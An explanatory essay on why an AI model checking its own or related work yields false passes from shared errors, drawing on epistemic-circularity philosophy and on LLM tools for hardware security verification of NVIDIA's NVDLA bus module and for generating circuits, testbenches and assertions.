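# When an AI model is both the checker and the thing checked

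## What it means for a model to check itself

Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) use AI models to check work as well as to produce it. A large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a huge body of text to write text and code on request, can write software and then review it, score other models' answers, and help write the tests that its own developers will run on it. This saves a great deal of human labour, but it has a problem that is older than computers: a checker prone to the same mistakes as whoever produced the work will approve those mistakes, and from the outside its approval looks just like a good checker's.

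We can define the terms with a simple example. A customer orders a shelf 80 cm wide from a carpenter. The carpenter's tape measure is missing its first centimetre, so every reading is 1 cm too high. The carpenter cuts a board that reads 80 cm but is really 79, measures it again with the same tape, reads 80 and delivers it.

The shelf is the *target*, the thing whose correctness or safety is in question. In other cases the target may be a circuit design, a program, an answer or a whole model. The carpenter with the tape is the *checker*, the person, program or model that gives the verdict. The order for 80 cm is the *specification*, the statement of what the target is supposed to be or do. The carpenter's verdict is a *false pass*, a verdict of "correct" or "safe" on a target that is not. It results from a *shared error*, an error that has the same cause in both target and checker, so the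 check cannot reveal it. A steel ruler from another shop would be an *independent referent*, a source of truth about the target whose errors do not depend on the target's errors. The ruler may be slightly off too, as long as its error has a different cause from the shelf's.

Measuring twice with the bad tape is still somewhat useful, because the second measurement would have caught the error if the saw had slipped and taken off another 5 cm. The steel ruler can only show whether the shelf matches the order. If the customer's alcove is 82 cm wide and the customer wrote 80 by mistake, a shelf that matches the order will pass the check but won't fit the alcove.

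### Four arrangements that share a name

People say that AI "checks itself" when they mean quite different things, and shared errors get in by a different door each time.

In the simplest case, a model writes an answer, then reads it and judges whether it is right. If a false belief picked up in training caused a mistake in the answer, the model still has that belief when it reviews the answer.

Often the judge is instead a copy or a relative of the target model. A copy is a second run of the same model that starts without the earlier conversation. It avoids mistakes caused by that conversation, such as those from a misleading hint by the user or an early error that later steps relied on, but it keeps mistakes that came from training. A relative is a newer version, a smaller model from the same family, or another company's model that learned from much the same text. It may share fewer errors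 with the target, but someone has to measure the overlap to find out.

A model may also help build a test that it will later take, by writing the questions, the expected answers or the scoring software. An ordinary program then scores the answers, but the model's errors can still affect the result. If the model misunderstood the task when it wrote the expected answers, it will probably misunderstand it in the same way during the test, and the program will mark the wrong answer as right. Inspecting only the scoring program will not reveal this error.

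The last arrangement, an AI tool checking a product made for AI, resembles the others mostly in name. *AI-Assisted Hardware Security Verification* (Hasan, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) surveys the use of AI tools, including LLMs, to look for security weaknesses in hardware designs. Its worked example is the NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator, an open-source design for hardware that runs neural networks. Although AI is on both sides of this check, the chip's purpose doesn't make the tool any more likely to miss flaws in the design. The check would be circular if an LLM had also written the design. The tool can still be wrong, so Hasan and colleagues insist that its output stay grounded in simulation, formal reasoning and benchmarks.

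### What a pass is worth

A little arithmetic shows how much the overlap matters. Let *c* be the share of the target's errors that the checker shares. It misses all of those. Of the remaining errors it misses a fraction *m*, through ordinary carelessness or weakness. Altogether it misses

c + (1 − c)m

of the errors. Now suppose that 10% of outputs are wrong, that the checker passes 95% of the correct ones, and that m = 0.2, so that it catches four in five of the errors it does not share. Out of 1,000 outputs, 900 are correct, and the checker passes 855 of them whatever the value of c. What changes is how many of the 100 wrong ones come through as well.

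| Share of errors in common (c) | Wrong outputs passed, out of 100 | All outputs passed, out of 1,000 | Chance that a passed output is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 875 | 2.3% |
| 0.75 | 80 | 935 | 8.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 955 | 10.5% |

If the checker shares none of the errors, a pass cuts the chance of a mistake from 10% to 2.3%. If it shares three quarters of them, then of every 100 wrong outputs, 75 get through because the checker has the same fault, and another 5 get through because it misses a fifth of the remaining 25. A pass then lowers the chance of a mistake only slightly. If it shares all of them (c = 1), a pass slightly raises the chance of a mistake, because the checker rejects only correct outputs.

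The pass rate in the third column rises as the checker gets worse. A manager who sees only the rise from 87.5% to 95.5% might well conclude, wrongly, that the work has improved.

Running the check again does not help much either. In the best case, each repeat is a fresh attempt at the errors that the checker does not share, so after three rounds it misses only 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, of them. If c = 0, about one in a thousand outputs that pass all three rounds is wrong. If c = 0.75, the 75 shared errors pass every round. Each round also rejects another 5% of the remaining correct outputs, if those rejections are independent too, so 8.9% of the outputs that pass all three rounds are wrong, slightly more than after a single check. Even if the repeats rejected no more correct outputs, this figure could not fall below 8.1%.

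A checker that caught every unshared error on its first pass would also reach that floor of 8.1%. As long as c stays at 0.75, checking more carefully can therefore remove almost no further errors. Halving c to 0.375 while keeping m at a mediocre 0.2 lowers the chance of error after one pass to 5.5%.

The model is crude because it treats a shared error as certain to pass, while a real LLM often gives different answers to the same question on different runs. Errors that appear only on some runs belong with the unshared ones, and repeated checking does remove them. A worse problem in using the formula is that c cannot be determined from the checker's verdicts. Finding out how many of the target's errors the checker shares requires an independent referent to identify those errors.

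### The driver and the fuel gauge

Philosophers have long debated this kind of check, which they call epistemic circularity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* defines an argument as circular in this sense when it supports the reliability of a source of belief with premises that come from that same source. In the eighteenth century, Thomas Reid compared this to asking a man whether he is honest.

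Jonathan Vogel gave the problem its standard modern form in 2000. A driver, Roxanne, has a very reliable fuel gauge but no evidence that it is reliable. She sees that it reads "full" and so believes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs, she concludes that the reading matched the tank on this occasion. She does the same for many days at different fuel levels. She ends up with a long list of matches and no mismatches, and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

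Roxanne has plainly learned nothing about the gauge, since she only compared its readings with themselves. Reliabilism holds that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne reads the dial reliably, the gauge is reliable, and generalising from a large sample is reliable too, so a reliabilist seems bound to say that she now knows her gauge is good. Vogel took that as a reason to reject the theory. In the arithmetic above, her procedure has c = 1 and never rejects anything, so a pass leaves the chance of error unchanged.

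In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum argues that her mistake was to run a "no-lose investigation". She starts without justification for the claim, and she knows in advance that nothing she does will count against it. If the theory is right, she also knows that she will end up justified in believing the claim if it is true. Titelbaum compares her to a king who wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man and orders him to tell tales of his conquests, true ones if he is and convincing inventions if he isn't. The king will hear similar stories either way. Titelbaum argues that a theory of knowledge must be false if it implies that the king can learn something from them, because an inquiry that could not have undermined a claim cannot support it.

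Vogel had considered this diagnosis and doubted it, because whatever process leads me to believe that I am conscious could not lead me to believe otherwise, and nobody thinks it defective for that. Titelbaum replies that I always have justification for believing that I am conscious, so I am never in Roxanne's starting position. I think the reply works, and it suits engineering well, where people run a check because they do not yet know the answer. Dipping a stick into the tank is a different sort of check from Roxanne's, since the stick can come out dry while the gauge reads "full".

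Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, places the mistake earlier, on the first day. If the gauge had five possible readings and picked among them at random, it would be right ten days in a row about once in ten million times. So if Roxanne were entitled to believe that the gauge matched the tank on all ten days, she could hardly go on doubting it. She plainly is entitled to doubt it, so she was never entitled to believe its readings about the tank. Barnett sees the circularity as only a symptom of the underlying mistake of trusting an unverified source about anything.

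### Easy knowledge, and why some circles look unavoidable

Stewart Cohen's work on "easy knowledge" shows an unwelcome consequence of Barnett's diagnosis. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cohen (2002) argued that the problem affects not only reliabilism but any theory on which a source can give us knowledge before we know that the source is reliable. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) discusses Cohen's best-known case, in which his son wants a red table and worries that the one in front of them in a furniture shop may be a white table under red lights. Cohen reasons that the table looks red, so it is red, so it is not a white table under red lights. Each step seems to follow, but the reasoning starts from the very appearance his son was worried about, and Cohen would have said the same thing about a white table under red lights.

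A number of philosophers accept some circularity as the lesser evil because of the ancient problem of the criterion. Suppose that, to avoid circularity, we had to know a source was reliable before we could learn anything from it. To find out whether it was reliable, we would need to check it against some known truths. Those truths would have to come from another source, which we would also have to check first, and so on until we ran out of sources and knew nothing.

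Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, argues that we can use a source of belief to justify the conclusion that it is reliable, provided that it is in fact reliable. Suppose I want to confirm that you really saw a goldfinch outside the kitchen window. If I look for myself, I rely on eyesight to check eyesight. Alston remarks that sending a second person to look makes little difference, and neither does using a camera, because someone has to look at the photograph. He suspects that perception, memory and reasoning are all "basic" in this way, so that any good argument for their reliability relies on them somewhere, but he says he has not proved it.

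Alston himself saw that that proviso offers little reassurance. If a crystal ball is reliable, its own record will also show that it is. An argument available to every source cannot distinguish the ones worth trusting from the rest. *Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity? (2016)* goes further, arguing that accepting circular arguments has worse consequences than Alston acknowledged.

I think someone who lets a model grade itself can claim little of this defence. It has force because nobody can step outside perception as a whole to check it. A fuel gauge can be checked with a dipstick, and most of what models produce can also be checked independently, such as by running the code, simulating the circuit or measuring the outcome. Barnett draws the line in nearly the same place. He lets people trust their own faculties without prior proof but requires it for outside sources, such as gauges and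 other people's testimony. A model is also an outside source to the engineer who reads its verdict.

### Exposing a fault and certifying its absence

A self-check can still be useful. The carpenter can discover the broken tape without another tool. Measured in one go, the shelf is 80 cm long. Measured in two parts, with a pencil mark between them, it is 81 cm, because the missing centimetre is counted twice. The two results can't both be right, so something is wrong with the tape or with how the carpenter is using it. But if the tape were instead stretched evenly along its whole length, the two parts would always add up to the whole, and the carpenter would never find a contradiction.

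The same distinction applies to eyesight. Alvin Goldman suggested comparing reliable eyesight with eyesight that errs at random, which we would notice because it would give us many inconsistent beliefs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that the more relevant alternative may be eyesight that misleads us systematically, which we would go on trusting.

Keith DeRose defended Descartes, who had tried to vindicate reason by reasoning. He argued that a faculty turned on itself might have revealed that it was unreliable, so the fact that it did not must be some evidence that it is reliable. Barnett calculates how much, using an island of knights, who always tell the truth, and fools, who answer at random. A visitor meets an islander who is equally likely to be either. If the islander says that another person, who is also equally likely to be either, is a knight, the visitor should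 believe it with a probability of 3/4. If he says that he himself is a knight, the probability is only 2/3. The islander is as accurate about himself as about others, but his errors about himself are all false passes, because the only mistake a fool can make about himself is to call himself a knight.

Still, 2/3 is better than the 1/2 the visitor began with, because some fools would have said no. But suppose the island also has knaves, who always answer falsely, and all three kinds of islander are equally likely. A knave asked whether he is a knight says yes, just as a knight does, so the answer doesn't distinguish consistent error from consistent truth. A "yes" raises the probabilities that the islander is a knight and that he is a knave by the same amount, and lowers the probability that he is a fool. The visitor's confidence in the islander's next answer therefore stays at 1/2.

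A contradiction between two answers proves that at least one is wrong without any outside help, though it may not show which. Agreement is much weaker evidence. It counts against faults that would have made the answers differ, but it is no evidence against the consistent, shared errors that c measures. *Is Epistemic Circularity Bad?* defends self-checking on roughly this ground, arguing that it is dogmatic to believe a witness is reliable because he says so, but that critically examining a large body of his testimony can be a fair way to judge his reliability. A lawyer's cross-examination, for example, catches a careless liar but may well miss an honest witness with a false memory.

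Once someone has a positive reason to distrust a source, more output from that source cannot restore the trust, because the doubt applies to that output too. Michael Bergmann made this point about colour vision, and it also holds for LLMs. Someone who has caught an LLM in a systematic mistake cannot establish that the mistake is gone by asking the LLM.

### Two claims to test

Two general claims seem to settle all such cases. One is that no system can verify itself, which people sometimes support with Gödel's theorem about what formal systems can prove. This claim confuses finding faults with certifying that there are none, two tasks that the example of the carpenter's tape separates. The tape measured in two parts shows that a system can find faults in itself. The claim is far more plausible for certification, where the interesting cases are those in which a system seems to come close.

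There is some reason to doubt the other claim, that a checker must be more trustworthy than what it checks. Suppose again that 10% of a model's outputs are wrong, and that a poor checker shares none of the model's errors but still misses half of them and rejects a tenth of the correct outputs. The checker's verdicts are wrong 14% of the time, so it is less accurate than the model, yet only 5.8% of the outputs it passes are wrong. The claim doesn't account for whether the two go wrong in the same places, and only evidence can settle that for a real checker.

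## AI tools checking an AI chip

Engineers look for security flaws in a chip while it is still only code. This code, called register-transfer level (RTL), describes what each part of the circuit does on every tick of its clock, and an ordinary computer can simulate it. Fixing a flaw at this stage costs far less than fixing it after manufacture, because it only requires editing a file. Finding flaws takes a lot of skilled labour, so researchers have begun to use LLMs for parts of the search.

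Hasan and colleagues at the University of Florida surveyed this work for the 2026 IEEE VLSI Test Symposium, a conference on chip testing. They leave three research questions open: how AI can automate the whole process, particularly for AI chips; how simulation, formal methods and structured security knowledge can reduce LLM hallucinations; and what benchmarks and criteria would make the results trustworthy at scale.

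The case study in the survey checks an AI chip, not the checking model, so any recursive verification problem is an inference that the survey itself does not make. The case study is more useful as an example of an AI-run check in which some conclusions have independent support and others don't.

### From a list of assets to a list of fixes

The process begins with a list of assets, the parts of the design that need protection, such as a register that holds an encryption key. If an asset is missing from the list, the later stages will probably ignore it. *LAsset* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026), by a team that overlaps with the survey's, presents a tool that uses OpenAI's GPT-5 to draw up this list. The LLM reads the specification and the RTL and proposes assets. It then drops any asset if it cannot describe a plausible attack on it or match it to an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration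 (CWE), a public catalogue of the kinds of flaw that lead to vulnerabilities. Finally, it criticises and revises its own list.

LAsset found 272 of the 302 assets (90%) on a reference list for NEORV32, an open-source processor. The paper reports 93% for 21 smaller designs, but its counts of 148 found and 15 missed come to 91%.

These figures count missed assets, which matter most to a user, but they depend on the reference lists. The team wrote the NEORV32 list by hand and then cross-checked it with GPT, Gemini and Grok. LAsset also runs on a GPT model, so if the human experts and the GPT models overlooked the same asset, the cross-check might well leave it off the list, and LAsset's omission would not count as a miss. For the smaller designs, the team used another group's list and found it incomplete, which suggests that specialists do not yet agree on what belongs on such a list. It lacked,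 for instance, two constants in a circuit for the SHA-3 hash function, and tampering with these would make the result wrong. The team concluded that comparing accuracy would be unfair, because real assets that LAsset found were marked as errors if they were not on the list, and compared only the share of listed assets found. But an incomplete list can inflate that share too, since nobody counts an asset that both the list and the tool left out.

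The next stage, threat modelling, works out how someone might attack the assets. *ThreatLens* (Saha, Al Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to extract security rules from a chip's specification and from the manual for RISC-V, the instruction set that NEORV32 uses. For physical attacks, such as disturbing the power supply, the engineer instead answers questions about the product, and the tool discards threats that don't apply. The tool produced 854 rules for NEORV32, including one that an attempt to read protected memory without permission must raise a fault. Saha and colleagues examined two of the rules in detail and showed that other researchers had already found violations of each in open-source designs. Those two rules are therefore worth testing, but this is little evidence about the other 852 or about rules that the tool failed to extract.

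In test planning, engineers turn each threat into inputs for a simulated circuit. The survey's examples include LLM4DV, in which an LLM writes inputs, receives a report of the behaviours those inputs did not trigger, and writes more to trigger them. Hasan and colleagues consider test planning one of the most practical near-term uses of LLMs because the output is structured and people can review it.

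Engineers then run the tests in simulation or use a formal tool to prove or refute an assertion, which is a statement that the circuit must always satisfy. AutoSVA and its later LLM-based extension generate such assertions from the RTL. A simulation shows how the circuit behaved on the inputs tried, whereas a successful proof covers every input that the model of the design allows. Rahman, Saha and colleagues point out in *Emulation-based System-on-Chip Security Verification* (2026) that such a proof still depends on its stated assumptions, and that specifying everything "secure" should mean for a whole chip is hard.

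The last stage is countermeasures. According to the survey, Ahmad and colleagues prompted LLMs to repair security bugs in RTL, and on one set of bugs the repairs beat those of earlier automated tools.

Farimah Farahmandi co-wrote the survey as well as the LAsset and ThreatLens papers, so the survey is not an independent assessment of all these tools. Its central requirement, grounding in simulation, formal reasoning and benchmarks, still applies to them. Hasan and colleagues add that a property written by an LLM is useful only if it compiles, executes correctly and meaningfully constrains the design. Software can check whether the property compiles and runs, but whether it meaningfully constrains the design depends on what the design is for, and a simulator has no information about that.

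### Thirty-one requests to a control bus

The case study applies the workflow to one module of the NVIDIA Deep Learning Accelerator (NVDLA), which runs convolutional neural networks, a type of model common in image recognition. Cai, who submitted a Linux driver for NVDLA, notes that NVIDIA's Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and similar machines, contains it.

A host processor controls NVDLA by sending it the settings for one layer of the network and a command to start, waiting for it to finish, and then sending more. These commands travel over the configuration space bus (CSB), which NVIDIA's *Hardware Architectural Specification* describes as "intentionally extremely simple", to a module called the CSB master. NVIDIA's *Integrator's Manual* says this module transfers them from the host processor's clock domain to the accelerator's. It also decodes the address in each request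 and forwards the request to the right unit. Some units move data in and out of memory, so an intruder who could send requests here might be able to expose or redirect the network's parameters and outputs.

Each request has 50 bits: 16 for the address, 32 for the data, one to choose between reading and writing, and one to ask for confirmation of a write. None of these bits identifies the sender or its privileges. The LLM workflow reported this format, and anyone can confirm it because NVIDIA lists the same four fields.

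The workflow identified five assets in the module: the handshake signals that start a transfer, the write data, the write control, the address-decoding logic and an interface that leads towards memory. It linked four of them to CWE-1220, "Insufficient Granularity of Access Control", and built its threat model around that entry. In this scenario, an untrusted sender discovers which addresses lead to which units, issues writes, and watches the module forward them. The workflow identified the root cause as a line of RTL that keeps the module's "ready" signal permanently on, together with the lack of any privilege check in the decoder.

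From this threat model the LLM produced a plan of five tests and the code to run them.

| Test | Requests | What the test sends |
|---|---|---|
| Direct write | 1 | A write to the main memory interface |
| Other data-moving units | 3 | A write to each of three more units |
| Read | 1 | A read request to the main memory interface |
| Address scan | 18 | A request to each of 17 mapped addresses and one unmapped address |
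| Rapid writes | 8 | Writes to the main memory interface in quick succession |

In simulation, the module accepted all 31 requests, and its ready signal never dropped. Monitors recorded 30 of the requests (29 writes and one read) at the ports of the units behind it, and the workflow flagged all 30 as security violations.

The one request of the 31 that wasn't flagged went to the unmapped address. The module accepted it like the others and sent it to an internal dummy destination that had no monitor, so the missing flag is not evidence that the module blocked it. NVIDIA's specification describes similar behaviour for reads, which return zeroes without an error when the address falls in a gap in the address map.

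Hasan and colleagues claim only that the tested requests cross this module's boundary without a local privilege check. They do not claim that every product containing NVDLA is exploitable, or that the requests would do damage beyond that boundary. The missing check may not matter if the surrounding chip already keeps untrusted senders off the bus.

They suggest three remedies: controlling access before requests reach the module, adding the sender's identity or privileges to each request, or turning the ready signal on only for authorised requests. The last remedy would need new information as well as new logic, because the present 50 bits don't show whether a request is authorised. The case study does not include a modified design or a second simulation.

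### Thirty deliveries or thirty violations

The simulator showed what the module does, independently of the LLM's reading of the RTL. If the LLM had misread the RTL and the decoder blocked some of the tested addresses, requests to those addresses would not have appeared at the ports, and the claim would have failed for them. The case study is therefore good evidence that the module forwards requests of this kind without checking privilege.

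The judgement that this is a violation came from outside the simulator. In the published test code, the word "unprivileged" appears only in the names and descriptions of tests, and the requests have no field for it. If the legitimate host processor sent the same data to the same address, the module would receive the same 50 bits. The workflow flagged every request that its monitors recorded at a port, so it would presumably have flagged the legitimate one too.

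NVIDIA's specification describes no access check on this bus. An engineer testing the module against that document could count 30 correct deliveries in the same simulation. Running more simulations would not settle which count is right, because both sides agree on where the requests went but disagree about what the module is supposed to do with them.

Confirming that a module behaves a certain way is thus separate from justifying the specification that makes the behaviour right or wrong. Here the simulation confirmed the behaviour, but the LLM workflow chose which assets mattered and set the rule that forwarding counts as a violation. That rule may still be a good one, since a company that had assumed the module would protect itself would want to know that it doesn't.

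A specification can have independent support too. Saha and colleagues took their rule about protected memory from the RISC-V manual, so an engineer can look up the relevant sentence and check whether the LLM understood it. A RISC-V processor that breaks the rule violates a published standard. For the CSB master, the company building the chip would need to state what may use the bus and which part of the chip must block everything else. With that statement, an engineer could tell whether the 30 requests revealed a flaw in the product.

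The simulation was sound, but it could not test whether CWE-1220 was the right label, because it would have produced the same 30 forwarded requests under a different one. MITRE's *CWE-1220* describes products whose access controls are too coarse to keep out everyone they should. One of its examples is an encryption key with a single setting for both reading and writing, so anyone allowed to read the key can also change it. The CSB master has no such access control, which makes the label doubtful. It might suit a complete chip whose access controls fail to distinguish between users of this bus, but the case study did not examine a complete chip. MITRE warns users not to force a match with a specific entry, and the broader "Improper Access Control" looks safer here.

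A mistake in the threat model can also carry over into the tests. The LLM workflow derived the tests from the threat model, so it would probably not write a test for an attack it had overlooked there. Running the tests correctly in the simulator would not reveal the omission. The workflow also linked the module's assets to five other CWE entries, but the survey reports no threat model or tests for those.

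The case study also doesn't give a rate of missed weaknesses. Engineers could estimate one by planting known flaws in the module, running the workflow without giving it their locations, and counting how many it found. Until someone does this, the earlier formula has no values for *c*, the overlap in errors, or *m*, the ordinary misses. Rahman and colleagues list sensitivity to weak ground truth among the main practical problems of AI-assisted security analysis, and the dispute over LAsset's reference lists is an example.

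The case study reports no formal proof either, but its main finding hardly needs one, because a single forwarded request is enough to show that the module can forward requests without a privilege check. Proof matters much more for the claim that a repaired module never forwards an unauthorised request. Fifty bits allow about 10¹⁵ different requests, so 31 successful tests would provide little evidence about the rest. A formal tool could cover them all, but somebody would first have to write an assertion that defines "unauthorised", and any mistake in that definition would also be in the proof.

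### When the recursion would be literal

The recursion would be literal if the checking model ran on a chip with the flaw it was checking for. Even then, the model would miss the flaw only if the flaw changed the model's output towards approval.

The missing privilege check would not do this by itself, because it does not affect the chip's arithmetic. An attacker would have to use the unprotected bus to interfere with the checking model, perhaps by making the accelerator read altered parameters from memory. A fault in the multiplication circuits could affect the model's output without an attacker. Most such faults would probably make the model worse in ways unrelated to the flaw under investigation. Only an unlucky coincidence or deliberate sabotage would produce a model that worked well in general but overlooked that flaw.

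The models in this section do not check the hardware they run on. Engineers do this kind of checking before the chip is made, so the model has to run on other hardware. LAsset and ThreatLens also used OpenAI's LLMs, while NVIDIA designed NVDLA for convolutional networks. The evidence comes from the simulation, which is ordinary software that engineers can run on a computer without an AI accelerator.

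Chip designers often reuse blocks from existing products, which could weaken this separation. A company might use an LLM to check a new accelerator while running that LLM on an older one that contains the same block. A flaw in the block would then be in both chips, though it would undermine the check only if it affected the LLM's verdict. The company could rule out an effect on any particular run by repeating the LLM's analysis and the simulation on hardware without the block. But if the LLM missed an attack because of something it had learned in training, it would probably miss it on the other hardware too.

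## One model writing a circuit and its tests

NVIDIA's engineers designed the accelerator in the last case, and the LLM only looked for flaws in it. LLMs also write circuits, and the same LLM often then writes the testbench, the code that feeds inputs to a simulated circuit and compares its outputs with the expected ones. If the LLM misread the specification when writing the circuit, it may well misread it again when working out the expected outputs.

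For example, a specification asks for a counter that starts at 0, goes up by one on each clock tick and wraps after 10 values, so it should run from 0 to 9 and then return to 0. The LLM writes `if (count == 10) count <= 0;`, where the 10 should be a 9, so its counter runs from 0 to 10 and wraps after 11 values. The LLM then writes a testbench with the same misreading.

| Tick | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
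|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value the specification requires | 8 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Value the circuit shows | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Value the testbench expects | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 1 |

The last two rows agree, so the simulation ends in a false pass. Other routine checks are unlikely to catch the error, because the code compiles, four bits can hold a 10, and a run of twenty ticks executes every line. A timer built on this counter would fire every 11 ticks instead of every 10, so it would run about 9% slow.

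Now suppose an engineer who has seen only the specification writes a one-line Python reference that computes the remainder when the tick number is divided by 10. On tick 10 the reference gives 0 and the circuit gives 10, so the simulation fails. Someone still has to reread the specification to find out which is wrong. The simulation must also reach tick 10, because the faulty counter is correct until then.

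Even this reference could contain the same error as the LLM's circuit. If the specification had said only "wraps after 10", both the engineer and the LLM might have taken 10 as the highest value, and the reference would then have matched the faulty circuit.

Early LLMs often wrote incorrect testbenches for their own circuits. *Towards LLM-Powered Verilog RTL Assistant* (2024) describes a system in which GPT-4 wrote both circuits and their testbenches. A manual review found 11 of 29 testbenches fully correct, and 10 of those 11 accompanied a correct circuit. The paper takes this as a sign that a good testbench leads to a good circuit, but easy tasks would produce the same pattern, because the model would get both right.

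People can write the reference by hand. *CorrectRTL* (2026) notes that earlier self-correcting systems relied on handwritten testbenches, which become harder to produce as designs grow. *CorrectHDL* (2025) instead gets its reference from a high-level synthesis tool, an older kind of software that translates a C or C++ program into a circuit. The system compares the LLM's circuit with that one. The tool's faults have little to do with the LLM's, so the comparison can expose mistakes the LLM made in writing the circuit, but not mistakes in the C program, since both circuits come from it. The paper's plan for future work is to generate the C program from a natural-language description as well. If an LLM does that and mistakenly writes a C program that counts to 10, both circuits will count to 10.

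### Assertions from the specification or from the circuit

Besides testbenches, an LLM can draft assertions for a formal tool to prove, working from either the specification or the RTL. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (Zheng, Imperial and colleagues, 2026) describes the drawbacks of each approach.

An LLM that sees only the specification cannot copy errors from the circuit. But the specification refers to "the counter", while the RTL may keep the value in a register called `cnt_q` and have separate signals for reset and enable. An assertion has to name those signals and specify the exact tick on which the 0 appears. The LLM has to guess these details, and a wrong guess produces an assertion that won't run or that fails on a correct circuit.

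If the LLM sees the RTL, it can copy the names and timing from the code, which makes the assertion more likely to run, but it can also copy the bug. From `if (cnt_q == 10)` it may derive the rule that a counter at 10 goes to 0 next. A formal tool will correctly prove this rule, because it is true of the faulty counter. Zheng and colleagues therefore want the RTL to settle implementation details without overriding the intent in the specification. AssertGen, one of the systems they cover, extracts what needs checking from the specification before it looks for the matching signals. For the counter, the limit would come from the specification and the name `cnt_q` from the RTL.

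LLMs do not always copy the bug. *LLM-Assisted Circuit Verification* (Liu, Lu and colleagues) cites AutoSVA2, in which GPT-4 read faulty RTL and still wrote correct assertions, which exposed previously unknown flaws. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4 knew how such circuits normally behave. That knowledge would help with a queue that loses data, which is wrong in almost any design, but much less with the counter, because many correct counters wrap after 11 values.

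A proof may also succeed without showing that the circuit is correct. The rule "a counter at 12 goes to 0 next" holds for both the faulty counter and the correct one, since neither ever reaches 12. Hassan, Nadeem and colleagues, in *Prompt. Verify. Repeat. LLMs in the Hardware Verification Cycle*, warn that a generated assertion may pass on a faulty design and create a false sense of security, so engineers must check the generated assertions too.

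One early system did this by translating each assertion back into English and comparing the result with the original requirement. Zheng and colleagues object that this tests whether the wording is consistent, not whether the circuit behaves correctly. In the counter example, the faulty rule might be translated as "the counter returns to 0 after 10", which reads almost exactly like the specification.

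### Tests written without sight of the circuit

*A Progressive Approach to Synthesizable RTL Design Generation Using LLMs* (Kong, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2026) presents VeriRefine, which is designed to catch misreadings of the specification before any circuit exists. An LLM turns the specification into a structured record of how each signal should behave, and it must support each rule with a sentence quoted word for word from the specification. The record can include a field for a counter's exact behaviour at its highest and lowest values, which Kong and colleagues added to prevent off-by-one errors like the one above. An audit then checks the record for unsupported rules, missing behaviour and contradictions. The LLM writes the RTL only after this audit.

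An LLM writes the tests from the original specification, without access to the RTL or the benchmark's reference design. If the simulation fails, another step decides whether the record or the RTL is at fault and sends that part back for repair, at most twice.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, VeriRefine solved 47 of the 50 tasks in the RTLLM v2.0 benchmark (94.0%) and 153 of the 156 in VerilogEval-Human v2 (98.1%). The same model solved 32 and 133 when it wrote the RTL directly. These scores come from the benchmarks' official testbenches, not from VeriRefine's own checks. Much of the gain came before any repair, since the model solved 41 and 143 with the audited record alone.

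The generated tests relied more on outside help than their description suggests. The LLM wrote only the inputs. On VerilogEval, a fixed program then ran the new circuit beside the benchmark's reference design and compared their outputs. In the counter example, this comparison would expose the error on tick 10, because the reference design would show 0. But an engineer developing a new chip has no correct reference design to compare it with. If the LLM also had to supply the expected outputs, hiding the RTL would stop it from copying a mistake in the code, but it could still misread the same sentence both when writing the circuit and when writing the tests.

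The quotations have a similar limit. The LLM can quote "wraps after 10 values" accurately and still record 10 as the highest value. A program can easily confirm that the quotation is in the specification, but confirming that it makes the highest value 9 requires interpreting it again.

The six unsolved tasks are consistent with this. Kong and colleagues attribute three of the failures to the benchmark. For example, one official testbench requires a handshake signal that the specification never mentions. In a fourth task, the specification allows a signal to appear either with the eighth input bit or one tick later, but the testbench accepts only the later time. Both timings match the specification, so the audit provides no basis for choosing between them.

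In the remaining two tasks, the mismatches stayed nearly the same through every repair. Kong and colleagues infer that the model kept the same misreading, which further debugging alone would not fix. Such misreadings count toward *c*, the overlap in errors. The benchmark exposed them here because it had a separate reference.

### A vote among imperfect designs

CorrectBench judges a testbench without a reference design. According to Liu and colleagues, it has an LLM write several RTL designs from the specification, even though many will contain errors, and runs the testbench on all of them. It records the results in a matrix of designs against test scenarios. If most designs fail the same scenario, CorrectBench attributes the failure to the testbench and has the LLM repair it.

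This is reasonable when the designs have unrelated errors, because ten designs with different errors are unlikely to fail the same scenario unless the testbench is wrong there. But a misreading shared by several designs changes the vote, as a made-up run with ten counter designs shows.

| Designs that wrap after 11 values | Where the testbench expects the wrap | Designs that fail | What the vote leads to |
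|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | After 11 | 8 | CorrectBench repairs a faulty testbench |
| 8 | After 11 | 2 | The faulty testbench passes |
| 8 | After 10 | 8 | CorrectBench "repairs" a correct testbench |

The vote does worst in the last row, where it turns a good check into a bad one. It can catch a mistake that the LLM makes on some attempts, but if the LLM makes the same mistake on most attempts, the vote keeps it.

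*LLM for EDA in Front-End Design* (Xu, Li and Schlichtmann, 2026) reports that CorrectBench produced passing testbenches 70.13% of the time, against 52.18% for AutoBench, an earlier system without the vote. ConfiBench, which combines several testbenches and leaves out the scenarios it rates least reliable, reached 72.22%. The improvement over AutoBench suggests that many testbench errors vary from one attempt to the next. But nearly three in ten of CorrectBench's testbenches still failed after attempted correction.

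Voting also helps in choosing circuits. VRank, another system that Xu and colleagues review, groups candidate circuits by their simulated outputs and chooses from the largest group. This raised correctness on VerilogEval by 10.5%. For the counter, VRank would choose the right design only if the right reading were the most common.

### Taking the existing circuit as correct

Engineers often want an LLM to tidy up or extend a circuit that already works. *Will AI mess my RTL?* (Homs, Palomar and colleagues, 2026) presents SVApshot, a tool for this situation. It takes the existing RTL as correct, and an LLM writes assertions that describe what the RTL does. A formal tool then tries to prove each assertion. If a proof fails, the LLM gets up to five attempts to revise the assertion to fit the circuit. The proven assertions form a snapshot, which engineers rerun after each later change.

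Homs and colleagues tried SVApshot on 14 modules. With GPT-4.1 mini, the proven assertions covered between 39.3% and 100% of each module. These percentages measure how much of the circuit the assertions reach, not how fully they specify its behavior. On one module with a single output, coverage was 93.9% although only 3 of the 59 assertions were proven.

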